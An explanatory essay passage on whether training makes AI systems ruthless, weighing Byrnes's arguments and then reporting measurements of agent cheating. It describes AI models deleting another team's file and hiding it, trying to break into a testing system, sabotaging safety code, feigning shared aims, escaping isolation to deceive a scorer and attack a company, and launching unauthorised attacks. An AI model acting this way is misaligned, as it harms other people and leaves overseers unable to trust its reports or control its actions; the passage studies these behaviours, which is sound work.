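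Developers could instead use a separate judge whose weights never change. But Byrnes expects that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the AI to fool it, and that gentle training would eventually be too weak to correct an AI that had drifted far.

Byrnes worries more that a model's own experience will dilute what it learned from human text. If a model starts with 15 trillion tokens of mostly human text and learns from another 5 trillion tokens of its own experience each year, human text makes up half of the total after three years and about 3% after a century. If results determine which experiences the model keeps, he expects the pursuit of results to replace the character that came from people.

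Interspersed character training would change this calculation. If it made up a tenth of all new data, its share of the total would approach a tenth as the original text's share shrank. Developers could also keep mixing in human text. A token's share of the data is also a poor guide to its influence. People learn for decades after childhood without losing the values they grew up with, partly because they interpret new experiences in light of those values.

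Dilution alone also doesn't make an AI ruthless. If honest and dishonest research methods worked equally well, selecting the methods that worked wouldn't tend to remove the honest ones, although they might still disappear by chance. Byrnes's argument therefore also depends on his claim that ruthless methods work better whenever they go undetected. A convincing lie can be very effective in business or politics, but dishonesty has almost no advantage in mathematics when a proof checker verifies the work.

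### Preferences about how to act

An AI could care about how it acts as well as about the results. Suppose it is choosing between a deceptive sales plan that scores 100 and an honest one that scores 80. If it subtracts 10 points for deception, the deceptive plan still wins by 90 to 80. If it refuses to consider deceptive plans, it chooses the honest one.

Byrnes accepts that such an AI is possible. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend and uses all their intelligence to be one, rather than grudgingly following a rule while looking for loopholes. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to need some preferences about results, but thinks it could have other kinds too. This makes him more hopeful than people who expect a superintelligence to care only about results.

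He considers three reasons why other preferences might disappear:

- **Competition between AIs** might favour those that care only about results. Byrnes doubts this because he expects a single AI to take control, and it could prevent rivals from arising without being that single-minded.
- **Reflection** might lead an AI to abandon preferences that get in the way of its goals. He thinks this is probably wrong, because an AI would use its intelligence to pursue whatever it wanted, including being a good friend.
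- **Training** might select AIs that care only about reward. He takes this one seriously, because the usual reward functions depend only on visible behaviour.

Byrnes therefore doesn't believe that consequentialist optimisation must make an AI ruthless. His claim depends on how people train AIs, and on nobody yet knowing how to give a powerful AI sincere preferences about its own conduct. Even an AI that refused to deceive anyone might learn to rule out too few plans. If a plan that misled customers using only true statements scored 95, the AI would choose it unless it recognised that this was also deception.

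### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

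| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its tie with Fable 5.2 is weak evidence that the two cheat at the same rate. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap too large for margins of that size to explain.

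Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked during tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one task that was unsolvable because of a mistake in its setup. A model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing system. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

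### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) found that learning to cheat on programming tasks can make a model misbehave in other situations. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

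This fits Byrnes's picture well, but another result from the study complicates it. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so they can't fully explain the sabotage. The model seems to have learned from human text that someone who breaks the rules is probably bad in other ways, but that cheating with permission doesn't imply this. Its human-like starting point therefore seems able to limit the damage from cheating as well as worsen it.

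*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Across 17 experiments with six leading models, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they moved to a new problem with no record of earlier cheating, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An optimiser trying to get its work accepted would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat, which suggests that imitation can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

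### Whether more reinforcement learning means more cheating

Newer models don't generally cheat more in Gray Swan's results, even though companies have been expanding the reinforcement learning stage of training. This suggests that the amount of reinforcement learning doesn't determine how much models cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI likewise found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of training, including safety training, have a large influence.

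Neither organisation measured how much reinforcement learning each model had received, and the companies don't publish comparable figures. More reinforcement learning could still encourage cheating, with developers offsetting the effect through better tests and safety training. The results do show that today's companies can build very capable models that rarely cheat in a particular set of scenarios.

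A low rate in one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, and Gray Swan's lowest rate belongs to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

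Cheating rates also can't show why a model behaves well. If developers trained away every kind of cheating they could detect, the measured rate would fall to zero whether the model had become honest or had only learned which kinds they could detect.
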